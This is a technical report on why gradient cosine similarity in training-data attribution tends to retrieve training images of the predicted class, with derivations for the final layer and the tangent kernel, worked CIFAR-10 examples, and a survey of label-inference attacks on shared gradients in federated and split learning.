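# Gradient cosine similarity in training-data attribution: why it finds training examples of the same class, and what that shows

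## What the gradient cosine measures and where it came from

Training-data attribution scores a model's training examples by their relation to one of the model's predictions. Methods are often tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and frog, with 50,000 images for training. Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10 labels a new photograph "cat". An attribution method scores each training image for that prediction, and a user takes the highest-scoring images to be the ones responsible for it.

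*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) sorts training-data attribution methods into three families. Influence methods estimate how the outcome would have changed if an example had been left out of training or given more weight. Similarity methods compare the model's response to the new input with its response to a training input. Game-theoretic methods divide the credit for a prediction among the training examples. The gradient cosine is a similarity method. In image classifiers, its top-scoring training example nearly always belongs to the class the model predicted.

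### From a prediction to a gradient

A classifier with $C$ classes turns an input $x$ into $C$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_C$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An example $z = (x, y)$ is an input and its label. Its cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, $\ell(z;\theta) = -\log p_y$, where $\theta$ is all the model's parameters. If the label is "cat", the loss is about 0.105 when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.303 when it gives 0.1.

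The per-example gradient, $g(z) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)$, lists the derivative of the example's loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with about 12,000 parameters, so each labelled image's gradient is a vector of about 12,000 numbers.

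The query $q$ is the new photograph plus a label, since without a label there is no loss to differentiate. Here the label is "cat", the network's own answer. Two simple scores then compare the query with a training example $z$. The gradient dot product is $g(q)\cdot g(z)$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient cosine divides that by both lengths:

$$\cos\big(g(q), g(z)\big) = \frac{g(q)\cdot g(z)}{\lVert g(q)\rVert\,\lVert g(z)\rVert}$$

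It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

### What a small training step does to the query

The dot product has a concrete meaning. Take one small step of gradient descent on the training example alone, which moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \varepsilon\, g(z)$. To first order, the query's loss changes by its own gradient times that movement:

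$$\ell\big(q;\theta - \varepsilon g(z)\big) - \ell(q;\theta) = -\varepsilon\, g(q)\cdot g(z) + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

So if the dot product is positive, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$, and if it is negative, training on $z$ raises it. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak et al., 2019) uses this expansion to study how far learning on one image carries over to another. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu et al., 2020) tested the approximation for steps of realistic size, using a small network trained on handwritten digits. For 100 random test images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step was 0.978.

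Dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths can reverse a ranking. For example, a model with only two parameters might have a query gradient of (3, 4). Training example A has gradient (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction and has length 1. Example B has gradient (30, 0), which points in a different direction and has length 30. The dot products are 5 for A and 90 for B, so a step on B helps the query eighteen times as much. But the cosines are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so cosine similarity ranks A first.

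Of the cosine's two divisions, only the one by the training example's gradient length can change the ranking. The query's gradient length is the same for every training example, so dividing by it leaves the order unchanged, as Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) point out in *RelatIF* for their own cosine-based score. Dividing by the training example's gradient length can be read as a choice about step size. With a fixed learning rate, the effect on the query is proportional to the dot product. Bacha and George instead scale the step so that the training example's own loss falls by a fixed amount, which divides the dot product by $\lVert g(z)\rVert^2$. If every step moves the parameters the same distance $\varepsilon$, the effect on the query is $-\varepsilon\,\lVert g(q)\rVert \cos(g(q), g(z))$, and the gradient cosine gives the ranking.

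The cosine therefore ranks training examples by how much training on them would lower the query's loss per unit of parameter movement, and ignores how far each example would move the parameters. A mislabeled image typically has a high loss and a long gradient, so it would move them a lot. An image that the model already fits almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero and would barely move them, yet its cosine with the query can still be close to 1. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of music-generating models, also separates gradient direction from gradient length, because either can produce a high dot product.

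### The rival scores

Later studies compared the gradient cosine with several other scores. In the formulas below, $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how that loss curves around the trained parameters. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature, and $h$ is a vector of hidden activations.

| Score | Formula | Do the labels enter? | Does a longer training gradient raise a positive score? |
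|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | $g(q)\cdot g(z)$ | yes | yes |
| Gradient cosine | $\cos(g(q), g(z))$ | yes | no |
| Influence function | $g(q)^\top H^{-1} g(z)$ | yes | yes |
| RelatIF | $\cos(H^{-1/2}g(q),\, H^{-1/2}g(z))$ | yes | no |
| Fisher kernel | $g(q)^\top F^{-1} g(z)$ | yes | yes |
| TracIn (checkpoint version) | $\sum_i \eta_i\, g_i(q)\cdot g_i(z)$ | yes | yes |
| Input cosine | $\cos(x_q, x_z)$ | no | no gradient used |
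| Hidden-activation cosine | $\cos(h_q, h_z)$ | no | no gradient used |

The influence function comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. Suppose a model has been trained to a minimum, where the average gradient over the training set is zero. Adding a small weight $\varepsilon$ to one training example $z$ changes the average gradient to $\varepsilon\, g(z)$. To bring it back to zero, the parameters must move by $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g(z)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient shows that the query's loss falls by $\varepsilon\, g(q)^\top H^{-1} g(z)$. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives the gradient dot product, scaled by $\varepsilon$.

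The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model that has reached its minimum. Pruthi and colleagues object that deep networks rarely reach a minimum. They also note that removing one of two near-identical images may change nothing, even if the pair mattered. Koh and Liang argue that the approximation still gives useful information when the derivation's assumptions fail.

Barshan and colleagues introduced RelatIF, short for relative influence, because influence functions kept returning the same few outliers and mislabelled images for quite different queries. They used both methods to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The influence function returned only 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave their labels a mean probability of 0.511. RelatIF returned about 26,430 distinct images, with a mean probability of 0.928.

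To get there they asked a constrained question: which example changes the query's loss most, if the overall change in the model's losses has to stay under a cap? The answer is the influence function divided by $\sqrt{g(z)^\top H^{-1} g(z)}$, the square root of the example's influence on itself. Up to a factor that is constant for each query, this is a cosine. Multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ stretches it along parameter directions in which the training loss is flat and shrinks it along directions in which the loss curves steeply. RelatIF is the ordinary cosine of the two gradients after that reweighting. If the loss curved equally in all directions, it would be the gradient cosine. (Barshan and colleagues work with $F$ here, and Hanawa and colleagues write the same score with $H$. A second version of RelatIF caps the movement of the parameters instead.)

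The Fisher kernel treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the fitted parameters affect the model's fit to both in the same way. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) uses the kernel to explain model predictions and recovers the influence function as a special case. The two formulas are similar because the Fisher information matrix $F$ can replace the Hessian $H$ for a model trained with cross-entropy. Hanawa and colleagues still test them as separate scores.

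TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues, measures influence over the actual training run, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of changing the training set. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up the drop in the query's loss at every step that used a given training example. If each step uses one example, these sums, added across all training examples, equal the total drop in the query's loss over training. Replaying the whole run for each query is impractical, so the version used in practice adds up gradient dot products at a few saved checkpoints, each multiplied by the step size $\eta_i$ at that checkpoint. With a single checkpoint, the score is the gradient dot product times a constant.

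That link is a reason for caution about any score computed only on the finished model, including the gradient cosine as Hanawa and colleagues define it. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that dot products at one checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step score better than dot products at the last checkpoint. Late in training, the losses have flattened and the gradients are small.

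The baselines are the cosines of inputs and of hidden activations. The first compares raw pixels and does not involve the model. The second compares activations, either in the last hidden layer (the feature vector) or in all hidden layers joined end to end. Neither uses a label, so if they retrieve images of the right class, they do it from the pixels or activations alone.

### Where the score came from

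Comparing gradients by their angle predates its use on neural classifiers. Jaakkola and Haussler proposed the Fisher kernel in 1998, and computer vision researchers adapted it to describe images. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) defines an image's Fisher vector using a statistical model of small image patches in general. The vector describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that image's patches better. It is a gradient of a log-likelihood, rescaled by the Fisher information, and is computed without class labels.

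Hanawa and colleagues trace the cosine between gradients to *Large-Scale Image Retrieval with Compressed Fisher Vectors* (Perronnin, Liu and colleagues, 2010). Scaling each vector to length one makes the dot product a cosine. *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* (Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues, 2012) describes a practical benefit of this scaling, which is that a search for an image already in the database returns that image first.

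Fisher vectors were originally scaled to unit length to correct for the effect of background. If only a fraction of a photograph shows anything distinctive, the Fisher vector shrinks in proportion, so the same object at two scales gets vectors of different length. Sánchez and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping photographs to a single object, which should leave the normalisation with less to correct. Yet removing the normalisation lowered average precision more on the crops, from 64.4% to 57.2%, than on whole images, from 61.8% to 59.8%. They took this as evidence for a more general explanation, that the scaling suits any high-dimensional vectors compared by dot products.

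The step to neural networks came from a problem with satellite images, described in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019). The researchers had trained a network to align aerial photographs with building maps, using training maps that were badly aligned. The median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, far better than the labels the network had learned from. They proposed that the network averages out label noise over similar inputs, and to test this they needed to know which inputs the network treats as similar.

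They define the similarity of two inputs by how much a parameter change that moves the output for one also moves the output for the other. For a network with a single output $f$, this is the dot product of the gradients of $f$ at the two inputs, divided by the squared length of the first gradient. This measure is not symmetric, so they also propose the plain dot product and the cosine. They prove that, for networks with a standard final layer, a cosine of exactly 1 implies identical outputs.

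Charpiat and colleagues chose gradients of the network's output over gradients of the loss because a similarity built on the loss depends on the training objective as well as on the network. With noisy labels, they argue, the loss gradient at the end of training points "in random directions", because only the label noise that the network could not fit remains. For a network with ten outputs, comparing two examples gives a ten-by-ten matrix, which they normalise and reduce to one number without singling out any class.

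Hanawa and colleagues credit Charpiat and colleagues with the score but define it with the gradient of the loss instead of the gradients of the model's output. This matters because changing an image's label changes its loss gradient but leaves its output gradients unchanged. Hanawa and colleagues' version therefore depends on the labels of both examples being compared, whereas Charpiat and colleagues had kept labels out of the score.

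Hanawa and colleagues wanted explanations such as "this is a cat because it resembles these earlier cats". They tested fourteen scores against minimal requirements for such explanations and recommended the gradient cosine. Bacha and George adopted it in 2025 because of those test results and because it doesn't require inverting a huge Hessian. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also includes gradients scaled to unit length among the variants it compares for language models.

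### Which label the query carries

Each training example has a label in the dataset, but researchers must choose one for the query. Hanawa and colleagues use the class that the model predicts for the test image. Fort and colleagues, who were studying generalisation, use the true label throughout.

The two conventions agree when the model is right. The small CIFAR-10 network in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments was right on about 72% of test images, so the choice changes the gradient for more than a quarter of them. If the network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, using the label "dog" gives high scores to training images whose gradient step would increase the network's confidence in "dog", while using "cat" gives high scores to images that would help correct the mistake. Someone asking why the network predicted "dog" wants the first list, and someone trying to fix the network may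 well want the second.

Explanations usually use the predicted label, and so does the identical class test, which measures how often the top-scoring training example has the class that the model predicted. If the model misclassifies a cat as a dog, a top-scoring training example of a dog therefore counts as a success.

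## Why the residual reveals the class: the derivation for the final layer

Image classifiers usually end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a feature vector $h$, the activations of the last hidden layer. The final layer multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ with one row for each class, so the score of class $c$ is the dot product of row $c$ with $h$. If we take gradients only with respect to $W$, the cosine similarity between two examples' gradients has a short exact formula, which shows how the labels affect it.

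### The gradient is a product of two vectors

Written in terms of the scores, the cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -s_y + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y] = r_c$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c = y]$ is one if $c$ is the label and zero otherwise. Together these numbers form the residual $r = p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a one at the label and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a model with the classes cat, dog and truck gives a photograph labelled "cat" the probabilities (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). The residual is (−0.30, 0.28, 0.02). A gradient step on this photograph raises its cat score and lowers the other two, dog much more than truck.

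The score $s_c$ changes with the weight $W_{cj}$ at the rate $h_j$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{cj}} = r_c\, h_j, \qquad \nabla_W\, \ell = r\, h^\top$$

The gradient is a matrix, and each of its rows is the same feature vector multiplied by a different entry of the residual. Mathematicians call this the outer product of $r$ and $h$. The small CIFAR-10 network of Hanawa and colleagues has ten classes and 16 features, so its final-layer gradient has 160 entries, but the 26 numbers in $r$ and $h$ determine all of them. (To include a bias for each class, append a constant 1 to the feature vector.)

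Now take two examples, a query with residual $r$ and features $h$, and a training example with $r'$ and $h'$. The dot product of their gradients is

$$\sum_{c,j} r_c h_j\, r'_c h'_j = \Big(\sum_c r_c r'_c\Big)\Big(\sum_j h_j h'_j\Big) = (r \cdot r')(h \cdot h')$$

By the same calculation, the length of each gradient is the length of its residual times the length of its feature vector. Dividing by both lengths gives

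$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(h, h')$$

Hanawa and colleagues derive this formula for logistic regression, which has only the final layer, so the input takes the place of $h$. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) uses the dot-product version to explain why influence scores between examples of different classes are so noisy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses it to detect when a classifier for tables of data is failing on new data.

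The labels enter only the first factor. If a training image is relabelled without changing the network, $r'$ changes but $h'$ does not. The feature factor can also favour the query's class, but only to the extent that the network gives images of the same class similar features.

### The sign argument

Hanawa and colleagues attribute the success of the gradient cosine to the signs of the residual's entries. The entry at the label is $p_y - 1$, which is negative, and every other entry is a probability, which is positive. Two residuals with the same label therefore have matching signs, so every product $r_c r'_c$ is positive and their cosine is too.

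Now take different labels, say cat for the query and truck for the training image. The cat entry is negative for the query and positive for the training image, and the truck entry is the reverse. The products for cat and truck are therefore negative, while the product for dog is positive, so the sum can be positive or negative. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that a positive score is more likely for a training example of the query's class.

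That leaves open how often a different class gets a positive score, and how high. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, who study when two training examples duplicate each other's effect, expand the residual dot product into probabilities:

$$r \cdot r' = p \cdot p' - p_{y'} - p'_{y} + \mathbb{1}[y = y']$$

The first term measures how much the two predictions overlap. The next two subtract the probability each prediction assigns to the other example's label, and the last adds one if the labels match. Heo and colleagues argue that if the predictions lean towards the true classes, the sum is positive when the labels match and negative when they differ.

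The residual dot product can also be positive when the labels differ, so a positive sign does not establish that two examples share a label. For example, the model might assign a truck image probabilities of (0.01, 0.29, 0.70). It classifies both this image and the cat photograph above correctly, but their residual dot product is 0.072 and their residual cosine is 0.42. Both images have "dog" as the runner-up, and the large positive product at dog outweighs the negative products at cat and truck.

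### The bound of one half

The size of the residual cosine separates pairs with the same label from pairs with different labels. It is at least 1/2 for any two examples with the same label and at most 1/2 for any two with different labels. The following derivation, which is this report's own, shows this from Hanawa and colleagues' factorisation.

The first step separates how unsure the model is from what it is unsure about. The probability not given to the label is $1 - p_y$. Let $q$ be the wrong-class distribution, which describes how the other classes share that probability: $q_c = p_c/(1 - p_y)$ for every class except the label, and $q_y = 0$. (From here on, $q$ stands for this distribution and no longer for the query.) For the cat photograph, $1 - p_y$ is 0.30 and $q$ is (0, 0.93, 0.07). The residual is then

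$$r = (1 - p_y)(q - e_y)$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ is positive and multiplies the whole vector. It affects the residual's length but not its direction, so it cancels in the cosine. The cosine therefore depends only on the two labels and the two wrong-class distributions.

The squared length of $q - e_y$ is $1 + |q|^2$ because $q$ is zero at the label. The entries of $q$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so $|q|^2$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if a single wrong class has all the probability not assigned to the label.

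**Equal labels.** The dot product of $q - e_y$ and $q' - e_y$ is $1 + q \cdot q'$, since both distributions are zero at $y$. Hence

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + q \cdot q'}{\sqrt{1 + |q|^2}\,\sqrt{1 + |q'|^2}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac12$$

The numerator is at least 1, because $q \cdot q'$ cannot be negative, and each square root is at most $\sqrt 2$.

**Different labels.** Let the query's label be $a$ and the training example's label $b$. The dot product is now $q \cdot q' - q_b - q'_a$. The two subtracted terms are probabilities, so leaving them out can only raise the result, and $q \cdot q'$ is at most $|q|\,|q'|$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

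$$\cos(r, r') \;\le\; \frac{|q|}{\sqrt{1 + |q|^2}} \cdot \frac{|q'|}{\sqrt{1 + |q'|^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} = \frac12$$

The last step holds because $t/\sqrt{1 + t^2}$ grows with $t$ and equals $1/\sqrt 2$ at $t = 1$.

The two ranges meet at 1/2, and only in extreme cases. The residuals of two cat images have a cosine of 1/2 if the model confuses one image only with dogs and the other only with trucks. The residuals of a cat image and a truck image have a cosine of 1/2 if the model confuses both only with dogs. A softmax with finite scores gives every class some probability, so neither case quite occurs, and the angle between two residuals is always less than 60° if they share a label and more than 60° if they don't.

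The proof assumes nothing about training. It holds for a network with random weights, for images the model gets wrong, and for any number of classes. It also holds when labels are wrong. A photograph of a truck labeled "cat" has a cat residual, so the bound concerns an image's label rather than what the image shows.

Ranking training examples by residual cosine alone therefore passes the identical class test on every query, provided that the query is labeled with its predicted class and the training set contains at least one example of that class. The ranking would pass even on an untrained network, and without comparing the images.

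### Two classes, and evenly spread errors

With two classes, the one wrong class takes all of the leftover probability, so the residual cosine is exactly 1 for equal labels and exactly −1 for different labels. The gradient cosine of the final layer is therefore the feature cosine, with its sign flipped when the labels differ. Among training examples with the query's label, only the features affect the ranking. This is consistent with Hanawa and colleagues' finding that the residual cosine alone performed at about chance level when they merged classes into two and tested whether it could find examples from the query's original subclass.

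With $C$ classes, suppose that the model spreads its errors evenly, so that each wrong class has a share of $1/(C-1)$. Then $q = q'$ whenever the labels agree, and the residual cosine is again 1. For different labels,

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{\dfrac{C-2}{(C-1)^2} - \dfrac{2}{C-1}}{1 + \dfrac{1}{C-1}} = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

That is about −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand. As the number of classes grows, residuals with different labels get closer to perpendicular, while those with the same label still point in the same direction.

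Nguyen and colleagues study the same case and conclude that gradients from different classes become closer to perpendicular as the model grows more confident. Their formula shows that the dot product approaches zero, but not that the angle approaches 90 degrees. If the model gives each label probability $\alpha$, the residual dot product for different labels is $-C(1-\alpha)^2/(C-1)^2$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.99$, it is about −0.000012, which is close to zero because both residuals are short. The cosine is −0.11 at every level of confidence. The residual dot product for equal labels is $C(1-\alpha)^2/(C-1)$, or about 0.00011 in this example, and it shrinks at the same rate, although they write that the score for equal labels stays large as confidence rises. In absolute value, it remains $C - 1$ times as large as the dot product for different labels, here nine times.

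### A cat, a second cat and a truck

Real models spread their errors unevenly. They confuse cats with dogs much more than with trucks, and a shared confusion can make the dot product misleading. Suppose we compare the cat photograph from above, as the query, with a training image of a cat that the model fits well and one of a truck that it mistakes for a dog.

Suppose the feature vectors of the two training images have the same length and make the same angle with the query's. The feature factor is then the same for both, so the table leaves it out. The three feature vectors cannot be identical, because identical features would give identical probabilities.

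| | Query: cat | Training cat | Training truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) |
| Residual | (−0.30, 0.28, 0.02) | (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.95, −0.97) |
| Length of residual | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| Dot product with the query's residual | – | 0.053 | 0.241 |
| Cosine with the query's residual | – | 0.99 | 0.43 |

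The dot product puts the truck first, by a factor of more than four. The cosine puts the cat first.

The truck has a larger dot product with the query than the training cat does because its residual is ten times as long. The maximum length of a residual is $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41, and the truck's is close to that because the model is almost certain of a wrong class. The truck's score also reflects a real effect. A gradient step on the truck sharply lowers its dog score, and because its features overlap with the query's, the query's dog score falls too. At a fixed learning rate, this step would improve the prediction for the query more than a step on the well-fitted cat.

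Hanawa and colleagues give a general condition for such reversals. A training example $j$ outranks a better match $i$ on the dot product whenever

$$\lVert g_i \rVert < \lVert g_j \rVert \cos(g, g_j)$$

where $g$ is the query's gradient. In the example, 0.13 is less than 1.36 × 0.43, or about 0.58. If $g_j$ is long enough, a cosine slightly above zero will do.

The wrong class that the truck resembles matters as much as the size of the model's error. If the model took the same truck for a cat, with probabilities (0.95, 0.02, 0.03), the residual would be just as long, but its cosine with the query would be −0.54, and training on this example would lower the cat score.

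### Where the guarantee ends

The bound of 1/2 applies only to the residual factor, and the gradient cosine multiplies that factor by the feature cosine. If both feature cosines are positive and a training cat's features are at least as close to the query's as a truck's, the cat always scores higher. But the truck can score higher if its features are sufficiently closer to the query's than the cat's are. For example, a cat with a residual cosine of 0.5 and a feature cosine of 0.3 scores 0.15, while a truck with a residual cosine of 0.45 and a feature cosine of 0.9 scores 0.405.

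For such a reversal in the worked example, the truck's feature cosine would have to be 2.3 times the cat's. The truck would also have to score higher than every training image with the query's label. Hanawa and colleagues scored 5,000 randomly drawn CIFAR-10 images, so each query had roughly 500 candidates in each class. If the residual cosine is negative, as it is for different labels with evenly spread errors, no positive feature cosine can make up for it. How often reversals happen has to be measured, and Hanawa and colleagues did measure residual cosines in their CIFAR-10 network.

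The score is also positive when the residual cosine and the feature cosine are both negative. A training image with a different label, a residual cosine of −0.9 and a feature cosine of −0.6 scores 0.54. It ranks above an image with the right label, a residual cosine of 0.8 and a feature cosine of 0.5, which scores 0.40. The positive score reflects a real effect, because in a two-class model, training a linear layer to label one feature vector "dog" also trains it to label the opposite vector "cat". This case cannot arise in the many networks whose last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, because feature vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine. It can arise in a logistic regression on centred data.

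The bound also requires the loss to have a single class as its target. *When to Trust a PFN* uses a method that doesn't meet this requirement. It briefly trains a model to fit known labels on one set of examples while disagreeing with its own predictions on new data. For the new data, the target is an even spread over all classes except the predicted one. The gradient still factorises, with $p$ minus the new target as the residual, but this residual is positive at the predicted class. If a new example resembles a known one and the model predicts the known one's label for it, the two gradients typically oppose each other, even though both examples belong to the same class.

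Finally, the formula covers the final layer only. In Hanawa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, that layer holds 160 weights out of about 12,000 parameters.

### Reading labels off shared gradients

Privacy researchers have used the same property of the residual to recover private labels. In federated learning, several parties train one model together, sharing gradients but not their data. An earlier attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, showed that an eavesdropper can reconstruct a private image from a shared gradient. The attacker starts from a random image and label and adjusts both until their gradient matches the shared one, but this method often produced the wrong label.

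Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) pointed out in *iDLG* that an attacker who sees only the weight gradients can work out the label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores is negative at the label and positive everywhere else. In the weight gradient $r\,h^\top$, the rows for the wrong classes therefore point in the direction of $h$, and the row for the label points the opposite way. With three or more classes, the label is the one whose row points opposite to all the others. With two classes, the two rows point in opposite directions, so the attacker also needs to know the sign of the features, which a ReLU provides.

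Zhao and colleagues tested this rule in 1,000 runs with randomly initialised networks. It recovered every label on three image datasets: handwritten digits with 10 classes, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and face photographs with 5,749 classes. The earlier attack recovered 89.9%, 83.3% and 79.1% of the labels, respectively. The networks were untrained, so the labels could be recovered from the gradients only because of the form of the loss. The rule needs a separate gradient for each example, which training-data attribution also uses.

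Two further attacks compare gradients with each other, as the gradient cosine does. In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) consider a media platform and an advertiser who train a model together. The platform runs the first layers, and the advertiser, who alone knows which users bought something, runs the rest and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. Although these gradients are not taken with respect to weights, the cosine of any two again splits into a sign and an angle when there are two classes. The sign is positive for equal labels and negative for different ones. The angle stayed below 90° in their measurements, so the cosine had the same sign. In a test on advertising data, they gave the attacker one gradient from a known positive example and ranked the other gradients by their cosine with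 it. The ranking separated positive from negative examples perfectly at every point they checked during the first 500 training steps.

Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, extend the attack to many classes. If the shared gradient is taken with respect to the final layer's input, it equals $W^\top r$, which depends on the residual and the weights but not directly on the feature vector. The attack groups the gradients into one cluster per class and uses a single labelled example to name each cluster. On six datasets, it came close to 100% accuracy under a range of settings. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists direct comparison of gradients, by distance or cosine similarity, as one of three dominant ways to infer labels from them.

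More recent attacks adapt the idea to gradients averaged over a batch of examples. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) applies the sign rule to the classification layer of a language model. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) first recovers an input, then tries each possible label and keeps the one that best explains the observed gradient.

Batch gradients also show that the shared direction reveals little about an individual image. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of a single image and the gradient of a batch. The cosine rose as more images in the batch had the same label, and the study attributes attackers' difficulty in reconstructing individual images from such batches to this similarity.

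## From the final layer to a whole convolutional network

In Hanawa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, about 99% of the parameters lie before the final layer, and the gradient cosine uses all of them. The residual also affects the gradients of these parameters, because the loss depends on them only through the class scores. But in these gradients the residual no longer separates cleanly from the image, so the bound of one half needs an extra condition.

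### The tangent kernel

Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $C$ class scores with respect to all the parameters, with one row for each class. By the chain rule,

$$g(z) = J(x)^\top r$$

The gradient is a mixture of $C$ score gradients, with the entries of the residual as the proportions. The dot product of two examples' gradients is

$$g \cdot g' = r^\top J(x)\,J(x')^\top r' = r^\top K(x,x')\, r'$$

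Here $K(x,x')$ is the tangent kernel, a $C \times C$ matrix for each pair of inputs. Its entry in row $c$ and column $d$ is the dot product of two gradients, that of score $c$ at $x$ and that of score $d$ at $x'$. It measures how much a small step that raises the dog score of one image, say, also raises the cat score of another. Charpiat and colleagues start from the same matrix in their label-free similarity. The labels enter only through $r$ and $r'$. The cosine is

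$$\cos(g,g') = \frac{r^\top K(x,x')\,r'}{\sqrt{r^\top K(x,x)\,r}\;\sqrt{r'^\top K(x',x')\,r'}}$$

Two results for the final layer hold exactly for the whole network. First, the residual is $(1-p_y)(q-e_y)$, so the model's uncertainty about the label, $1-p_y$, multiplies the gradient of every parameter and cancels in the cosine. Second, with two classes, the label affects only the sign of the cosine. The gradient cosine is then the cosine between the two images' gradients of the score difference, with its sign flipped if the labels differ.

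### When the residual separates again

Suppose that $K(x,x')$ is a number $k(x,x')$ times the identity matrix for every pair of images, including each image paired with itself. Then

$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(r,r')\;\frac{k(x,x')}{\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(x',x')}}$$

The first factor is the residual cosine, with its bound of one half. The second compares the images and ignores their labels.

The final layer's contribution to $K$ always has this form, with $k = h \cdot h'$. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the whole kernel as

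$$K(x,x') = (h \cdot h')\,I + W\,K_h(x,x')\,W^\top$$

where $K_h$ is the tangent kernel of the features, which describes how a step that changes one image's features changes the other's. The second term can mix the classes. If the cat and dog rows of $W$ point in similar directions, because fur and legs count towards both classes, a change in the earlier layers that raises the cat score tends to raise the dog score as well. The cat–dog entry of $K$ is then large.

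Large off-diagonal entries do not necessarily disturb the class signal. The entries of a residual sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of $K$ leaves $r^\top K r'$ unchanged. The effect of the off-diagonal entries depends on whether some pairs of classes overlap more than others.

An uneven overlap can reverse a ranking. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and $K$ has ones on the diagonal, 0.8 for cat with dog, and zeros elsewhere. To isolate the effect, we use this $K$ for every pair of images. The query is a cat that the model partly mistakes for a truck, with probabilities (0.70, 0.02, 0.28).

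| | Training cat, partly mistaken for a dog | Training dog, partly mistaken for a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.70, 0.28) |
| Cosine with the query if $K$ is the identity | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Cosine with the query if cat and dog overlap | 0.39 | 0.87 |

With the overlap, the dog scores much higher than the other cat. Training on the dog raises "dog" relative to "truck", which also raises "cat" relative to "truck", the correction the query needs. Training on the other cat mainly separates cats from dogs.

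### How nearly diagonal real kernels are

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that in a fully connected ReLU network with random weights, the kernel's off-diagonal entries become negligible relative to its diagonal ones as width grows, with the ratio shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Their proof does not cover trained networks, but they also measured the kernel on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in four architectures, two of them residual networks, before and during training. They concluded that in most practical networks it is "very far from being diagonal".

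Earlier measurements suggest the opposite. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, used cosine similarity to compare the gradients of class scores across images. Gradients of the same class's score had an average cosine of about 0.67, whatever the images showed, and were slightly more similar when the images belonged to that class. Gradients of different classes' scores were nearly perpendicular on average. These patterns held in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training.

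The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A $10 \times 10$ kernel has ninety off-diagonal entries and ten diagonal ones, so if each off-diagonal entry were a tenth the size of a diagonal one, the off-diagonal and diagonal sums would be almost equal. Fort and Ganguli also average over all pairs of classes, which lets positive and negative overlaps cancel and can hide a strong overlap between two classes, such as cat and dog.

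Another experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues suggests that the off-diagonal entries can matter less than their size implies. They predicted the classes of CIFAR-10 images once with the full kernel and once with each $10 \times 10$ matrix replaced by a single number times the identity. After 50 epochs of training, the two sets of predictions were almost the same, although the kernels were not. The researchers could not explain why. The predictions were fitted to 1,000 images at once, so the experiment doesn't show how the replacement affects the cosine for a single pair of images.

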